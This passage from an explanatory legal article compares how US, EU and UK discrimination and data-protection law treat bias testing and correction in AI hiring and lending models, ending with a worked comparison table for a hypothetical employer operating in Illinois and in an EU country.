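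New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, which also cover automated hiring tools. The same year, the president ordered federal agencies to abandon the disparate-impact doctrine.

Colorado passed the most far-reaching law, a 2024 act that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, and then revised it. Colorado's general anti-discrimination law applies to employers whatever happens to the AI act.

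Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of certain hiring tools. Employers must publish the selection rates or scores by sex and race, but the city sets no limit on the gap between groups. Fines are up to $1,500 per violation. A state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

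The federal government has tried to restrain such laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. The executive order of December 2025 then told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. General discrimination laws that also cover software are harder to challenge than laws written only for AI, because they have applied to human managers for decades.

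Private claims also continue, despite the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. According to Husch Blackwell, a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion legally flawed on July 1, 2026, arguing that the office had ignored how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. They also fear that the opinion will encourage employers to use untested AI tools. An employer that stops testing because federal agencies have lost interest could still be held liable in a lawsuit brought by a worker or a state.

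### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law allows a rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Because the rule must be necessary, the employer itself has to address whether the aim could be achieved another way.

A 2017 ruling on the Greek police shows how this works. The police academy required all applicants to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court of Justice accepted that the police need to be fit for their work. But some police work requires little physical force, and height is a poor measure of fitness. The academy could have tested physical ability directly, which would have disadvantaged women less. The Court left the final decision to the Greek judges but indicated that the rule did not appear justified.

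Similarly, an employer whose model uses a rough proxy for ability will have trouble showing that the proxy is necessary if it could measure the ability directly at a reasonable cost. A bank that refuses loans to people with low incomes has a better case, since income affects whether they can repay, but the bank may still have to show that it could not assess this in a less harmful way.

EU protection also depends on the characteristic and the field. The rules on race and sex cover both work and access to services such as loans. Those on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly cover work, though many countries' own laws go further.

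### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

A company usually cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that it is useful. The ban on sex-based insurance premiums is an example. The law makes narrow exceptions, such as for genuine occupational requirements, and EU law is more lenient about age, allowing differences in treatment that serve a legitimate employment policy.

A model can discriminate directly without having a protected characteristic as an input. If a criterion corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, courts treat it as the characteristic itself. The standard example is pregnancy, because refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson also cite British courts, which held that a rule based on the state retirement age was direct discrimination because the age differed for men and women. They say EU law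 treats exact proxies the same way.

Most proxies in a model are less exact. In the hiring example, only 90% of the people in the south belong to B, so the company would argue that using location is at most indirect discrimination, which it can try to justify.

A Bulgarian case suggests a way round this argument. In a mostly Roma district, an electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high for customers to read. In other districts it placed them at 1.70 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most people in the district. Otherwise it would be indirect discrimination and need justification. The Court also held that the shopkeeper in the district who brought the complaint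 could rely on the law even if she was not Roma.

A trained model has no reasons, so a court would have to decide whose reasons count. In the hiring example, the neighbourhood affects the score only because managers rejected members of B, which supports treating the model's use of it as direct discrimination. Against this, the developer did not know why the neighbourhood mattered, and the model treats the southerners from A in the same way. The first argument is stronger in Europe than in the United States because European law does not require a hostile motive. If it succeeded, the company could not justify using the neighbourhood on the ground that it is useful.

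### What European law means for corrections

Replacing the managers' ratings with fair test results should cause no difficulty under discrimination law in either Europe or the United States. Choosing a less discriminatory model before deployment is easier to defend in Europe, because employers there have to avoid causing unnecessary disadvantage, and comparing models is a natural way to do it.

Separate cutoffs are direct discrimination unless they qualify as positive action, the European term for measures that compensate a disadvantaged group. The EU directives allow member states to adopt such measures, so an employer also has to check what its national law permits. The Court of Justice has set strict limits on them. In 1995 it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. In 1997 it accepted a similar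 rule that made an exception when reasons specific to an individual man favoured him. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. A fixed bonus for every member of B would be hard to reconcile with these decisions, because a model applies it automatically.

The legality of reweighing and averaging out is less clear. Both apply the same cutoff to every applicant, and an employer could present them as removing discrimination instead of granting a preference. That description fits if the old decisions were discriminatory. If the records are accurate and the employer changes the results to offset unequal conditions, the correction looks more like positive action, and the limits on preferences may apply. Wachter and colleagues' view that EU law aims to level the playing field supports such corrections in principle, but it does not remove those limits.

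### Data on ethnicity and health

The GDPR generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religious belief, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can compare the results of men and women under the ordinary rules. The employer needs a specific exception to compare results by ethnicity or disability.

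Guessing ethnicity from surnames faces the same restriction, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall into a special category if they reveal sensitive information indirectly. Explicit consent is one exception, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers processing for a substantial public interest, but that processing must have a basis in law.

The EU's AI Act originally created a legal basis for bias correction only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) replaces it with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI. The changes entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

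Under Article 4a, an organisation may process special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also has to meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
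- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

For employers and for systems that are not high-risk, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the strict necessity test, and the final text keeps it for everyone.

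Some of these conditions will be awkward in practice. A vendor has the model while its customers have the applicants, so the ban on sharing data could prevent either from running a complete test. It could also exclude the independent auditors and researchers whom critics of self-testing would prefer. Deletion protects privacy, but it prevents a company from using the same data later to check whether the bias has returned. A second check matters because a corrected model can develop new biases, as Amsterdam's welfare model did.

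Article 4a allows an employer to process ethnic data to correct a model, but discrimination law still determines which corrections are lawful, including whether the employer can set a lower cutoff for one ethnic group. The rest of the GDPR also applies, so the employer must still inform applicants and have an ordinary legal basis for using their data. The article states that it does not oblige organisations to look for bias if they are not subject to the duties on high-risk providers.

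Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and take measures to prevent and correct it, but later than planned. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that for systems used in employment and access to essential services, the date has moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The legislators made Article 4a available earlier so that providers could prepare. European companies may therefore test for bias before the AI Act requires most of them to do so, though the ban on discrimination already applies.

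### The United Kingdom

British law closely resembles EU law on direct and indirect discrimination, but the AI Act does not apply to systems used only in Britain. The Data Protection Act 2018 instead allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. They may not use this exception to make decisions about a particular person, so it suits testing for gaps between groups much better than setting a separate cutoff for each group.

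In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a rule disadvantages their group but do not have to explain why. Minority candidates in the case had passed a Home Office promotion exam at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew the reason. The ruling could matter for complex models, whose results even the developer may be unable to explain.

An employer in Britain may decide, case by case, to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group over another of equal merit. Cheshire Police tried to extend this rule by treating 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally good, then choosing among them partly by protected characteristics. A tribunal ruled in 2019 that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not equally good. Likewise, a company could not correct for a biased model by setting a low cutoff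 on its score and calling everyone above it equally qualified.

### One employer's model under both systems

Suppose the hiring company plans to use its model in Illinois and in an EU country, and groups A and B differ in ethnic origin. The model's inputs include neighbourhood but not group. The table shows what the company could do about the gap before it deploys the model.

| Correction | Illinois | EU country |
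|---|---|---|
| Compare pass rates by group | Allowed, though the results may become evidence | Allowed under Article 4a if strictly necessary |
| Replace the managers' ratings with work-test results | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reweigh the old records by group | Unsettled, with a risk of claims from A | Unsettled, and needs Article 4a for the ethnic data |
| Use the group in training and average it out | Unsettled, but easier to defend than reweighing | Unsettled, and needs Article 4a for the ethnic data |
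| Set a lower cutoff for B | Forbidden | Direct discrimination, unless it is valid positive action |
| Choose a model without the neighbourhood | Probably allowed, and required if the neighbourhood is a zip code used as a proxy | Allowed, and probably required |

The company's best option in both the United States and Europe is to give its past applicants a fair work test, retrain its model on the results and remove neighbourhood from the model's inputs. It can defend each step as relevant to the job.

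If the company had already used the old model and told 500 northerners that they had passed, its position in Illinois would be closer to New Haven's. Withdrawing those results because too few members of B had passed could be disparate treatment. But the company probably has the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires, because its model learned from biased decisions, B's pass rate is 11% of A's, and an equally valid alternative exists. New Haven had a detailed exam that its supplier had based on interviews with firefighters.

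In the EU country, the company would not need such evidence before it stopped using the neighbourhood, because it has no valid reason to use that information. It would need to document why it could not find the gap without ethnic data, keep those data away from outsiders and delete them after the correction.

The 50 members of A who live in the south have a better chance of a remedy in Europe. The model rejects them for the same reason as their neighbours from B, so they could follow the Bulgarian case and argue that a rule which disadvantages B also harmed them. Britain added a similar right to the Equality Act in 2024. In Illinois they would struggle to bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, because the model favours their group.
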